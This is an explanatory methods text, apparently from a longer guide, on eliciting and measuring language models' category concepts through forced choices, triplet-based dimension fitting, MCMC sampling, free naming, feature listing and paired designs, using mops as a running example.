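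Adding an example to the prompt made the first-token method's results worse. When the instructions included a dummy question with the reply "Answer: C", the method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% with a strict instruction and no example. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but any model that starts its reply with something other than the answer can produce the same error.

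Rescaling can hide how unlikely the model was to give any of the options. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01 (invented numbers), the rescaled share of "yes" is 67%, although the model would begin with some other word 97% of the time. The total probability of the options is worth reporting alongside their shares, because a low total means that the model was not really answering the question at that point.

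How researchers can measure a model's answers often depends on their access to the model. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares the scores of the possible answers for open models, but for closed models it can only record whether the reply contained the right answer. Some companies reveal some of the probabilities. When Duan, Li and Cai (2024) described *MacBehaviour*, their software for running psychology experiments on models, OpenAI's chat interface returned at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If "no" is not among them, its probability is small but unknown.

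Asking the model for the probability of an answer is no substitute for measuring it. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model that learns from the prompt that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can state this figure correctly but still sample "heads" and "tails" with probabilities that do not match it. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models were asked to give an answer with a specified probability, but their actual rate hardly followed the requested one and instead jumped from one extreme to the other. A model's reply to "How likely would you be to call this a mop?" is therefore a separate judgement, and may not predict how often it says "mop".

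The experimenter must also choose between asking all the questions in one conversation and asking each in a new one. Duan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete sentences about people with made-up names, such as "Although Pelcra was sick", and counted the pronouns. When many sentences shared a conversation, it used feminine pronouns for 64% of the names that ended in a vowel, like Pelcra, and 34% of those that ended in a consonant, like Pelcrad. With one sentence per conversation, the figures were 68% and 8%. The gap also widened for the two other models. The instructions were worded slightly differently in the two experiments, which may explain part of the change, but separate conversations are the safer default unless the aim is to copy a human experiment in which each person saw all the questions in sequence.

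### The order of the options, the options on offer and refusals

A model may favour an option because of its place in the list. The usual correction is *counterbalancing*, which means asking the question with the options in every order. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), for example, has a model predict which of two replies will win, once in each order, and averages the two predictions. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options of each question ten times.

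Averaging a model's score differences over both orders of the options recovers its preference exactly if the bonus for coming first is constant, while averaging the probabilities gets the direction right but pulls the result towards 50%. Suppose a model's score for "mop" exceeds its score for "broom" by 1, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2 (invented numbers). With "mop" first, the difference is 1 + 2 = 3, and the probability of "mop" is 95%. With "mop" second, the difference is 1 − 2 = −1, and the probability is 27%. The two probabilities average 61%, but the two score differences average 1, which corresponds to 73%, the probability without any bonus. An experimenter who recorded only the most likely answer in each order would see one "mop" and one "broom", and could easily conclude that the model had no preference.

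A triplet has six possible orders, and asking all six takes six times as many queries as asking one. With thousands of triplets, a random order for each is usually good enough. Randomising turns order bias into noise, which makes the answers less predictable but doesn't favour any object.

Counterbalancing doesn't correct for the choice of options, which can affect the answers just as much. A model will be more likely to choose "mop" for the plastic bags if the alternatives are "hammer" and "spoon" than if one of them is "duster". Kim and colleagues found a related effect in image classifiers, whose apparent preference for shape or texture depended on which categories were allowed as answers. Adding "none of these" as an option helps distinguish a good fit from the least bad one. Sun and Zhang similarly let GPT-4o buy neither brand.

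A simple check is to remove an option and ask again. Suppose a model chooses "mop" 70% of the time, "broom" 20% and "duster" 10%. If removing "broom" changes nothing else, "mop" should rise to 70/80, or 87.5%. A very different figure would show that including "broom" had changed how the model compared the other two, for instance by drawing attention to the floor.

Models also refuse to answer, or reply with something that isn't on the list. The smallest Llama 2 model in Wang and colleagues' study refused about half of the survey questions, and it refused every question about moral scenarios in a separate knowledge test. Reading only the first token can miss such refusals. The survey questions included "Refused" as an option, but refusals were still a major cause of disagreement between the first-token answers and the written ones. Leaving refusals out of the count can also mislead. If a model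 answers yes 40 times and no 10 times, and refuses 50 times, "yes" makes up 80% of the valid answers but 40% of all runs. If one version of a story causes more refusals than another, a difference between the remaining answers may have nothing to do with the feature the experimenter changed. Refusals are rare for questions about household objects, though photographs of the objects sometimes cause them.

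### From triplet choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues developed SPoSE, a method that turns a large number of triplet choices into a set of dimensions. It gives every object a weight on each dimension and measures the similarity of two objects by their *dot product*, which is calculated by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the results. Here is an invented example with two dimensions.

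| | Cleaning | Long handle |
|---|---|---|
| mop | 1 | 1 |
| sponge | 2 | 0 |
| rake | 0 | 1 |

The dot product is (1 × 2) + (1 × 0) = 2 for the mop and the sponge, 1 for the mop and the rake, and 0 for the sponge and the rake. The probability that a pair is the most similar of the three is a *softmax* of these numbers, the same formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities:

p(pair) = exp(dot product of the pair) / (sum of exp(dot product) over the three pairs)

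Since e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, the sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are .67, .24 and .09. The model pairs the mop with the sponge 67% of the time, which makes the rake the odd one out.

In a real experiment the choices are known and the weights are not. A computer starts with random weights on, say, 100 dimensions and adjusts them step by step to minimise

−(sum of ln p(chosen pair) over all triplets) + λ × (sum of all weights)

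subject to the rule that no weight may fall below zero. The first part shrinks as the recorded choices become more probable. The second part is a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so that each object ends up with substantial weights on only a few dimensions, which is what *sparse* means. Researchers set λ by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts triplets they had held back. Dimensions on which every object has a negligible weight are then dropped.

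Without these two constraints, the dimensions would be arbitrary. Rotating all the objects' weights together would replace "cleaning" and "long handle" with two mixtures of them, but leave every dot product, and so every predicted choice, unchanged. The constraints rule out most rotations, because most would make some weights negative or spread them over more dimensions. The constraints also make a weight easier to interpret, as the amount of some property the object has.

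The recovered dimensions can vary with the random starting point of the fitting. Zheng and colleagues obtained 49 dimensions from 1.45 million human choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. When they repeated the fitting from other starting points, about 39 dimensions on average had a close match in another run, with a correlation of at least 0.8, so roughly a fifth depended to some extent on the starting point. Muttenthaler and colleagues developed a successor, VICE, which estimates how uncertain each weight is and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have weights reliably above zero. They found its dimensions more reproducible than those from the earlier method.

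Muttenthaler and colleagues also derived a formula for how many triplets are enough. For 100 objects, at most ten dimensions and weights rounded to seven levels, it gives about 98,000. With that many, the error on new triplets will almost certainly be less than ten percentage points above the error on the triplets used for fitting. The formula is conservative, and small studies can use far fewer triplets. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) describes a three-dimensional arrangement of words, fitted by a related method to most of 3,600 human judgements. This arrangement predicted 75% of the remaining judgements, which matched the level of agreement between people.

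After the fitting, people have to decide what each dimension represents. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked at the twelve objects with the highest weights on each dimension. Ten authors described what the objects had in common in one or two words, and the lead authors then chose a label. They acknowledge that each dimension combines several attributes and that the label names only one.

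The label given to a dimension is a hypothesis. If a mop, a sponge and a towel had the highest weights on a dimension, "cleaning" would be a natural label, but so would "absorbent" or "soft", because all three objects have all three properties. To test "cleaning" against "absorbent", an experimenter needs new objects that have only one of the two properties, such as a broom, which cleans but doesn't absorb, and blotting paper, which absorbs but doesn't clean. An experimenter who favours "cleaning" should predict that the broom will have the higher weight, and then collect triplets that include both objects. Random triplets from a fixed set of objects are unlikely to include such cases, just as comparing ordinary mops with hammers doesn't show which property of a mop determines the use of the word "mop".

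### Dimensions from language models

In a 2025 study in Nature Machine Intelligence, Du and colleagues applied SPoSE to ChatGPT-3.5 and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early Google model that takes images. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged in an earlier study. Gemini received photographs, as people had, while ChatGPT received the objects' names with short definitions. When Gemini refused to respond to a photograph, the researchers substituted another image. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number that earlier work had found for people.

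| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible prediction | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The second row is the *noise ceiling*, which researchers estimate by asking the same question repeatedly. If someone chooses the rake in 70% of repetitions, no method can predict those choices more than 70% of the time. Du and colleagues report that the dimensions reach 87% of the ceiling for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini. However, random guessing is right a third of the time, which is already about half the ceiling. Counting only the part above chance, the dimensions capture about 74% of what is predictable in each model and 91% in people. The models' choices evidently had some regularities that a fixed set of weights per object could not capture. A preference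 for the first or leftmost object would be one example, because it repeats reliably but SPoSE does not account for order.

The ceilings are puzzling because repeated answers to an identical prompt should almost always agree at the temperature Du and colleagues used. They set it to 0.01, at which a lead of 0.05 in the scores makes the leading token about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. Sun and Zhang note that the company's servers can cause some variation, but a ceiling of 65% implies a lot of variation.

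Both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport, as people did. The models also split some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock and frozen treats. People had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT ignores colour when it judges objects, because the definitions it was given mostly described what kind of thing the object was. Du and colleagues point out that descriptions of the individual photographs would have conveyed colour and texture, and would have brought the model's choices closer to people's. Gemini saw the colours, so its lack of such dimensions is better evidence, at least for a model of that generation.

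Du and colleagues tested whether these dimensions relate to categories. They averaged the weights of all the objects in each of 18 categories, such as tools or furniture, and assigned each object to the category with the nearest average. This gave the right category for 83% of objects with ChatGPT's dimensions and 78% with Gemini's, compared with about 10% by chance. The dimensions therefore contain enough information to sort objects into these categories. But the categories came from the database that supplied the objects, and nobody asked the models whether a given object was a tool, so it remains unclear whether the models' own category judgements follow the dimensions.

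A trained set of weights can also suggest which dimension decided a particular choice. Researchers delete one dimension, recalculate the probability of the chosen pair and note the change. In the invented example, deleting "cleaning" changes the three dot products from 2, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 0, and the probability of pairing the mop with the sponge drops from .67 to .21. Deleting "long handle" instead raises it from .67 to .79, so cleaning mattered more to this choice. This result describes the fitted weights and doesn't show whether the language model itself used anything like "cleaning".

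In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (October 2026), E, Du and colleagues used this method on human choices. For each triplet, they found the human dimension whose deletion changed the probability most, and had a language model write a short justification of the human choice in terms of that dimension. They then trained models from the Qwen3-VL family on the justifications and choices, and measured how often the models chose the same object as people on 453,642 new triplets.

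| Model size | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Chance is 33.3% and the noise ceiling for people is 68.7%. For recovering features from triplets, the most important difference is between the first two columns, which show the same untrained models without and with an instruction to reason. The largest model barely beat chance when it had to answer at once, but came close to its trained version when it could reason first. Dimensions fitted to its immediate answers would probably differ considerably from dimensions fitted to its reasoned ones. Du and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to answer before explaining, which is similar to the condition in the first column.

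Training raised agreement with people, but the main comparisons are with untrained models. These comparisons don't show how much of the increase came from the justifications and how much from seeing tens of thousands of human choices. A model trained on the choices alone would be the natural control.

E and colleagues also tried naming the decisive dimension in the prompt of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, but its agreement with people fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. Du and colleagues had expected that directing a model's attention to an attribute such as "red" would make its choices more human. The model may have been unable to apply the named dimension properly. Alternatively, a label such as "metallic" may leave out much of what the dimension captures, in which case the result is weak evidence against assuming that labels fully describe their dimensions.

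### Finding a category's typical member from two-way choices

Triplets show which properties matter across many objects. Another method, *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, starts from one category and searches for the items that fit it best. Statisticians use it to draw samples from a probability distribution that they cannot calculate directly. Psychologists adapted it by letting a person make the choices that a computer would normally make. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) puts GPT-4 in the person's place to find out what colour it associates with strawberries, lemons, chocolate, grass, eggshells and lavender. The study represents each colour by three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness.

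1. Start with a random colour.
2. Propose another. In 90% of cases the proposal was close to the current colour, and in the other 10% it came from anywhere in the colour space, so that the search could not get stuck.
3. Ask GPT-4 which of the two better matches a strawberry, option A or option B, with the positions assigned at random.
4. Make the chosen colour the current one, record it, and return to step 2.

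Zhu and colleagues repeated this 500 times in each of four separate chains per object. The early colours in a chain reflect its random start, but most later ones suit a strawberry. The colour visited most often estimates the category's typical member, and the spread of the visits shows how much variation the category allows.

The method does more than climb towards the best colour. Suppose that red suits a strawberry three times as well as pink, and that GPT-4 chooses between them in that proportion, so it picks red 75% of the time. A chain that is at pink moves to red with a probability of 0.75, and a chain that is at red moves to pink with a probability of 0.25. If it spends three quarters of its time at red, the moves in the two directions balance, because 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25 × 0.75. The time spent at each colour is then proportional to how well it fits. In general, writing p(x) for how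 well colour x fits the category, the requirement is

probability of accepting x′ over x = p(x′) / (p(x′) + p(x))

together with a rule that x′ is as likely to be proposed from x as x from x′.

A language model need not satisfy this requirement, and temperature affects whether it does. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 1. At 0.5, odds of three to one would become nine to one, and the chain would make the category look narrower. If the model strongly prefers option A, randomising the positions stops that preference from favouring any colour, but many choices still depend on position alone, so the chain wanders more and the category looks broader.

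Zhu and colleagues compared Markov chain Monte Carlo with three other methods. In *direct prompting*, GPT-4 states a colour for a strawberry. In *direct sampling*, it answers yes or no to random colours, most of which look nothing like a strawberry. In *Gibbs sampling*, it repeatedly fills in one missing number of the three that define a colour, taking each number in turn. They then measured how closely each method's results matched colours people had produced in an earlier experiment. Markov chain Monte Carlo came closest for four of the six objects, both in the overall distribution and in the most typical colour. Gibbs sampling did best on eggshells and on the typical colour of lavender, and it settled much faster, usually within ten steps. For strawberries, direct prompting gave the closest distribution.

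None of the methods matched people well. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the best score for any object was 0.80, and most scores were above 0.9. The measure may explain part of the mismatch, because it divides the colour space into 1,800 cells and 500 samples can fill only some of them. Two chains with the same underlying distribution could therefore overlap poorly.

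A more basic problem is that similarity to people's answers is the wrong test of whether a method reveals what GPT-4 associates with strawberries. If GPT-4 associates them with a pinker colour than people do, an accurate method should show that, and would score worse as a result. The human colours also came from a version of Gibbs sampling that averaged five people's answers at every step, which presumably narrowed the distribution. A better test would be to use the results to predict GPT-4's choices between new pairs of colours. Chains with different starting points must also agree, which Zhu and colleagues did check, but a consistent bias could make them all agree on the wrong colour.

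The same procedure could work for mops if a few numbers described each object, such as its handle length, the softness of its head and how much water it absorbs. If a chain stayed within a narrow range of absorbency while the handle varied from ten centimetres to two metres, that would suggest that the use of the word "mop" depends more on absorbency than on handle length. The chain would also test combinations that no experimenter had thought of. But it could not reveal a feature that the descriptions left out, so if no number represented the object's intended purpose, the chain would find a typical mop without showing whether purpose matters.

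## Collecting free names, feature lists and examples

A forced choice about Jane's plastic bags that offers only "mop", "broom" and "duster" can't reveal that the model would have called them a squeegee, however many times it is run. Open questions remove this limit, but someone then has to sort the answers.

Free naming shows how specific a word the model uses by default ("tool", "mop" or "string mop"). In *feature listing*, the model lists the properties of mops in general, which can include properties the experimenter hadn't thought to test. When the model lists members of a category, such as kinds of mop, its answers suggest which members are typical and how they may vary. In sentence completion, the model continues a phrase such as "Mops with torn heads are", which shows whether it still ascribes a general property of mops to them in that context. Requests for definitions and reasons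 are also open questions, but the answers are claims about a category, which may not match the model's category judgements.

Asking models to name colours freely can reveal distinctions that a fixed list of words would hide. Research on people has long used eleven basic colour words. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed small open models 957 plain colour samples and asked "What would you call this color?" 100 times for each. The models had 21 terms in common, which made up 68% of all answers. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 separated out "light blue" and "dark blue". Both would probably have answered "blue" if they had been given only the eleven basic words as options.

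Free names can also indicate which feature matters. For the shared terms, hue supplied 58% to 74% of the information that hue, saturation and brightness together gave about the name. Part of hue's lead comes from the method, which divided hue into 20 steps and the other two into 10 each, because a finer scale can carry more information. This difference in scale doesn't affect comparisons between models. Brightness supplied 31% of the information for Qwen2.5 and 14% to 16% for the other models.

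### Coding free answers

A coder has to split free answers into single features before anyone can count them. "A long-handled tool with an absorbent head" contains at least three. The coder must also decide which phrases mean the same thing and how general each feature should be, since "cotton", "cloth" and "soft material" could be one feature or three.

These decisions can change the result. Suppose a model writes ten lists of the features of mops. "Has a long handle" appears in five lists, "used for cleaning floors" in four, "absorbent" in three and "soaks up spills" in three. No list with "soaks up spills" also contains "absorbent" or "used for cleaning floors". (All these numbers are invented.)

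| How the coder treats "soaks up spills" | Most frequent feature |
|---|---|
| as a separate feature | long handle (5 lists) |
| as another way of saying "absorbent" | absorbency (6 lists) |
| as another way of saying "used for cleaning floors" | purpose (7 lists) |

All three codings are defensible, but the first suggests that the model relies most on shape, the second on absorbency and the third on purpose. Writing the coding rules before looking at the totals helps, as does checking whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable rules.

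The usual test of a coding scheme is whether two people who apply it separately agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each label 80% of features "purpose" and 20% "other", they would agree on 68% of features by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 82%, kappa is only about 0.44, which is (0.82 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68).

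Bolognesi, Pilgram and van den Heerik (2016), in *Reliability in content analysis*, took features that people had listed and sorted them into types, such as parts and materials. With an existing scheme of 19 types and no training, the coders' agreement (kappa) was 0.36. One difficulty was that "treat", as a feature of ice cream, could be an evaluation or a category that includes ice cream. A different scheme with four broad types raised kappa to 0.76.

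They then spent five sessions revising the second scheme, adding examples, counterexamples and a flowchart. On new features, their kappa was 0.88 for the four broad types and 0.84 for twenty narrower ones. Three newcomers, who had only the written materials, reached 0.84 and 0.81. Agreement was now higher with twenty types than it had been with four, so the number of types can't have been the whole problem. The newcomers' results suggest that clear definitions and examples accounted for much of the improvement.

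Language models can do the coding too, but agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) classified instructions written for coding agents and found a kappa of 0.67 to 0.80 between models, but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and people. The models may have agreed because they shared the same tendencies. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) warns that human coders, too, can agree because they share an overly cautious reading of a code. It recommends testing a model on the actual coding task first, because it found a much larger difference between the best and worst models than between the best model and the best human.

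*The Grounding Gap* (2026) checked model coders in two ways. It compared six of them with human labels for 2,077 word-property pairs. It also had a model and people code the same lists, which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had written, to measure how much the choice of coder changed the study's final scores. The second check matters more for finding out which features a model relies on. Scattered errors may largely cancel out, but a coder that consistently files "soaks up spills" under purpose will change the conclusion. Having a model code its own lists is especially risky, because it may merge the features that the experimenter wants to separate.

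### Missing features and verification

A model's leaving absorbency off its list for "mop" is weak evidence that absorbency is irrelevant to how it uses the word. A model that learned from people's writing may well share their habit of leaving out the obvious. Lists are also limited in length. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "has a long neck". Most people list it for giraffes and swans and for little else, but when asked directly, most agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have long necks too.

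In *verification*, the experimenter pools the features listed for all the categories, then asks directly whether each feature applies to each category. Suresh and colleagues started with lists from 50 people, which contained about 25,000 different features. Software merged phrases with nearly identical meanings, such as "is furry" and "feels furry", but kept "is hairy" separate. This left about 20,000 features, and they randomly sampled about 8,200 of them. Pairing each sampled feature with each of 786 concepts gave almost 6.5 million pairs, too many for people to check.

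They therefore looked for a model that could judge pairs in place of people. At least five people judged each of 10,545 pairs, and the 6,122 pairs on which they were unanimous became the test set. Google's Flan-T5 XXL was among the best open models but answered "true" too readily, so they used GPT-4o to recheck its "true" answers. After verification, the average concept had about 700 features instead of 20, and the share of features that applied to only one concept had fallen from 78% to 5%.

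The increase from 20 to 700 probably exaggerates how much people leave out. Each person saw at most 75 words, so there were fewer than five lists per concept on average, and more lists would have filled some of the gaps. Some of the added features are probably false too. Suresh and colleagues report a d′ above 3, which measures how well a judge separates true pairs from false ones. A judge that accepts 93.3% of true pairs and 6.7% of false ones scores 3.0. If, hypothetically, 300 of the 8,200 features applied to a concept, this judge would accept 280 of them, along with about 530 of the 7,900 that did not apply. The test set also left out the pairs on which people disagreed, which are presumably the hardest.

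The added features still carried useful information. Suresh and colleagues built 1,424 triplets on which the original and verified lists gave opposite answers. The original lists, for example, made an accordion more similar to a geyser than to a flute. When 31 people judged these triplets, the majority choice matched the verified lists on 86% of them. The advantage would be smaller on ordinary triplets, since these were selected because the lists disagreed.

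To study a model's own concepts, the same model should both list the features and verify them. If it lists "absorbs water" for sponges but not for mops, verification will show whether it also accepts the feature for mops. Verification can't recover a feature that appears in none of the model's lists, so the pool should cover many categories and include features that the experimenter suspects matter. Verification is also a forced choice, which carries the risk that the model tends to answer yes. Including some plainly false pairs, such as a mop that "has wheels", will show how strong that tendency is.

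### The level at which a model names things

People who see a photograph of a beagle usually call it a dog rather than a beagle or an animal. Rosch called this middle level the *basic level*. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, also tend to use this level. They gave each model 28,250 images, 50 from each of 565 basic-level categories, and asked it to describe the main subject "in minimal words". An answer counted as basic-level if it contained the category's name.

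In a second condition, Sawyer and colleagues prompted the model to name the kind of expert who studies the object, claim to be one and then describe the object. Human experts tend to use more specific names in their own field, so they expected fewer basic-level answers. The table gives the share of answers that contained the basic-level name.

| | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, all images | 60% | 52% |
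| Ordinary prompt, living things | 64% | 55% |
| Ordinary prompt, other things | 58% | 51% |
| Expert prompt, all images | 54% | 49% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that Llama and Molmo both prefer the basic level, as people do, and that this preference weakens in the expert role. The scoring makes both conclusions less certain. "Passenger airplane" counts as basic-level because it contains "airplane", although it is a more specific name. The remaining answers, 40% for Llama and 48% for Molmo, could be more general names, more specific names, synonyms or mistakes. Coding every answer as general, basic, specific or wrong would help separate these possibilities.

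The expert prompt may also have lowered the basic-level rate without any shift towards specific names. Answers were limited to 30 tokens, and the model had to use some of them to state its profession, so it may sometimes have run out before naming the object. The ordinary prompt may have raised the rate, because it asked for minimal words and basic-level names are often short. Without that request, the models tended to write long descriptions that mixed several levels, and showed no clear preference.

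### Producing members of a category

In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and dressers. Eight open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, did the same task in Italian, five times per category. The researchers then searched a large collection of Italian web text for every phrase the models produced. On average, 67% of the phrases occurred there at least once. The figure was 82% for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and 53% for Mistral 7B. Across all the models, it was 85% for foods and 52% for plants.

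Many of the other phrases looked like extensions of a familiar pattern. Llama 3.1 70B listed a five-armed candelabrum, then candelabra with other numbers of arms, including thirteen. It also listed dressers for toys, for stationery and for the hallway. These inventions would be errors in a list of established types, but they are useful evidence about the model's concepts. They suggest that, in those concepts, the number of arms on a candelabrum can vary freely, and so can a dresser's contents and location. A forced choice would show that a candelabrum can have thirteen arms only if the experimenter had thought to include one.

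A phrase can be missing from the web text without being an invention. Pedrotti and colleagues class a geranium "with oak leaves" as nonsensical, but the oak-leaved geranium is a real plant, *Pelargonium quercifolium*. They also list the red and green "jungle cock" among the inventions, although both are real birds, known in English as junglefowl. The model may have translated these names too literally or worded them unusually. The check can also pass a wrong answer. One answer for "foot" was *piede di porco*, literally "pig's foot", a common Italian phrase that means "crowbar".

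The models' lists also differed from people's. Pedrotti and colleagues ranked the members of each category by how early and how often they were named, and compared the top five. The best model, Mistral's Nemo 12B, shared 24% of its top five with people, and the average was 17%. A model can have a category even when its overlap with people is low. For dogs, Nemo gave the German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, labrador and Siberian husky. Three of these were in the human top five, and the other two are also dog breeds. Llama 3.1 70B named 26 real kinds of orchid, compared with five for people.

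Newer models can still produce narrow lists. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared animal lists from 82 people with lists of about the same length from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played 30 occupations to make their lists more varied. Using a separate model to measure similarity in meaning, the researchers found that people's animals were more spread out and that people made bigger jumps from one animal to the next.

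None of the eight temperatures tested, from 0 to 1, reproduced the human pattern on every measure. Raising the temperature didn't have a steady effect either. The size of GPT-4o's jumps was statistically indistinguishable from people's at 0, 0.45, 0.6 and 1, but not at the four settings in between. With only 30 lists per setting, some of this may be chance. An animal missing from a model's lists may therefore be one that the model readily classifies as an animal but rarely lists.

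### Completing sentences about a category

An experimenter can let the model complete a sentence freely, or choose a word and measure how probable it is as the continuation. Mun and colleagues mainly did the second in the LECAT framework. Their score is the logarithm of the chosen word's probability minus the logarithm of the most probable next word's probability. If "fast" has a probability of 0.1 after "airplanes are" and the most probable word has 0.4 (invented numbers), the score is ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. A score of 0 means that "fast" is the most probable word. Unlike a forced choice, this score compares the chosen word with the model's whole vocabulary.

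Mun and colleagues predicted how the context should change the score, and counted how often it changed as predicted in each of twelve base models. They made four comparisons. In the one between red airplanes and airplanes with broken engines, the models did no better than chance.

| "Fast" should score | Share of pairs that followed the prediction |
|---|---|
| about as high or higher after "airplanes are" than after "red airplanes are" | from 71% in the smallest model to 96% in some larger ones |
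| higher after "airplanes with strong engines are" than after "airplanes are" | from 82% in the smallest model to about 50% in the largest |
| higher after "airplanes with broken engines are" than after "slow airplanes are" | 10% to 24% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the last row, so the models consistently did the opposite of what Mun and colleagues predicted. Word association is a likely reason, since "slow" and "fast" often occur together, and one contradictory phrase, "unintelligent pigs are", contains the word being measured, "intelligent". The prediction is also doubtful for some items, such as toy pigs, which are a weakening context for "intelligent" even though a toy pig is no more intelligent than an unintelligent one. The low figures are therefore better evidence that word association affects the scores than that the models misunderstand the categories.

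To check the probability scores against open-ended answers, Mun and colleagues had the models continue phrases such as "Red airplanes are known for being". They then used a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge whether each continuation implied the feature. These judgements correlated at 0.88 with the probability scores, but this correlation comes from only twelve averages, so the two methods could still disagree on many individual items.

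They also trained a small model, with 68 million parameters, on children's stories that included two invented categories, "pezzdens", which are fast, and "valins", which are poor. The training text varied between versions. When the text only repeated the basic fact, the model kept the association in irrelevant contexts 90% of the time, but a strengthening context raised the score in just 3% of comparisons. When the text instead described contexts in which the feature did or didn't apply, the model kept the association in irrelevant contexts 35% of the time, and a strengthening context raised the score in 62% of comparisons. A mixture of all the kinds of text gave the best overall result, with 51% of comparisons in the predicted order. These figures come from one small model and two categories, so they may not carry over to large models.

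The sample completions show that the choice of opening matters. The model trained on repetition continued both "The valins are" and "The valins were" with "poor". A model trained on a mixture ordered by difficulty also continued "The valins are" with "poor", but after "The valins were" it wrote that they were very excited and had a big box of shiny coins.

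## Comparing forced choices with free answers

A model may say yes when asked whether Jane's bundle of waxed cloth is a mop, but call it a squeegee when asked to name it. If a concept governs how a model applies a word across tasks, we need to know whether the model relied on the same feature for both answers, and we can't tell this from either kind of question alone.

### The paired design

In a *paired design*, the experimenter asks the same model both kinds of question about the same items. Both prompts describe the object in the same words and end with either "Is this a mop?" or "What would you call this object?" Each question needs its own conversation, because a model that has just read the word "mop" may repeat it as the object's name.

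The rates of the two answers are hard to compare directly, because a model can accept a name much more often than it produces it. The experimenter can instead compare how much each feature changes each answer. If p₁ is the rate when the feature is present and p₀ the rate when it is absent,

effect = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

The rate is the share of "yes" answers for the yes/no question and the share of answers that contain "mop" for free naming. The following example is invented.

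| | Says yes to "mop" | Names it "mop" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mop | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Same object, but the head doesn't absorb | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Same object, but made by accident | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The effect of absorbency is 3.79 on the yes/no answers and 3.35 on the names, so it matters about equally to both. The effect of the object's history is 0.75 on the yes/no answers and 1.79 on the names. History therefore seems to matter more when the model has to come up with a name itself.

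A difference between forced-choice and free answers means little unless it is larger than the difference between two wordings of the same question. Gavrikov and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B the same forced-choice question in ten neutral wordings. The model preferred the pictured object to the printed word under every wording, but the strength of that preference ranged from 68.8% to 99.0%.

With many items, the experimenter can also correlate the two kinds of answer across items. Noise limits this correlation. If repeating the yes/no task gives results that correlate at 0.90 with the first run, and repeating the naming task gives 0.50, the correlation between the tasks can't be expected to exceed √(0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.67. A correlation of 0.6 would then be close to full agreement.

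Each feature can show up in both tasks, in one of them or in neither, and each outcome leaves several explanations open.

| Where the feature has an effect | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| Both tasks | The model relies on the feature in both, or on something that varies with it, such as a word in the description. |
| Forced choice only | The question or the options drew attention to the feature. Or another name was the favourite in free naming, whatever the feature's value. Or the coder merged answers that differed. |
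| Free answers only | The yes/no answers were already close to 0% or 100%. Or the feature changes which correct name the model picks, but not which names it accepts. |
| Neither task | The model ignores the feature. Or the change was too small, or another feature was enough to settle both answers. |

An effect on both forced choices and free answers is the best evidence that a feature belongs to the model's concept. But both tasks use the same description, so a flaw in the wording can affect both results. If "waxed cloth" makes the model less likely to answer "mop" in both tasks because the phrase rarely occurs near that word, the results will wrongly suggest that the material matters to the model's concept of a mop.

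### Competition between names

A model can respond differently to forced-choice and free-answer questions without contradicting itself. Suppose, in an invented example, that we show it a photograph of a poodle. When asked whether each name fits, it accepts "poodle", "dog" and "animal" 98% of the time each. When asked to name what is in the photograph, it answers "poodle" in 38% of runs, "dog" in 60% and "animal" in 2%.

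The acceptance rates can add up to 294% because the model can accept more than one name. Each naming run produces only one name, so the naming rates add up to 100%. The model almost never produces "animal", though it accepts it as readily as the other two. It produces "dog" most often, which matches people's preference for the basic level.

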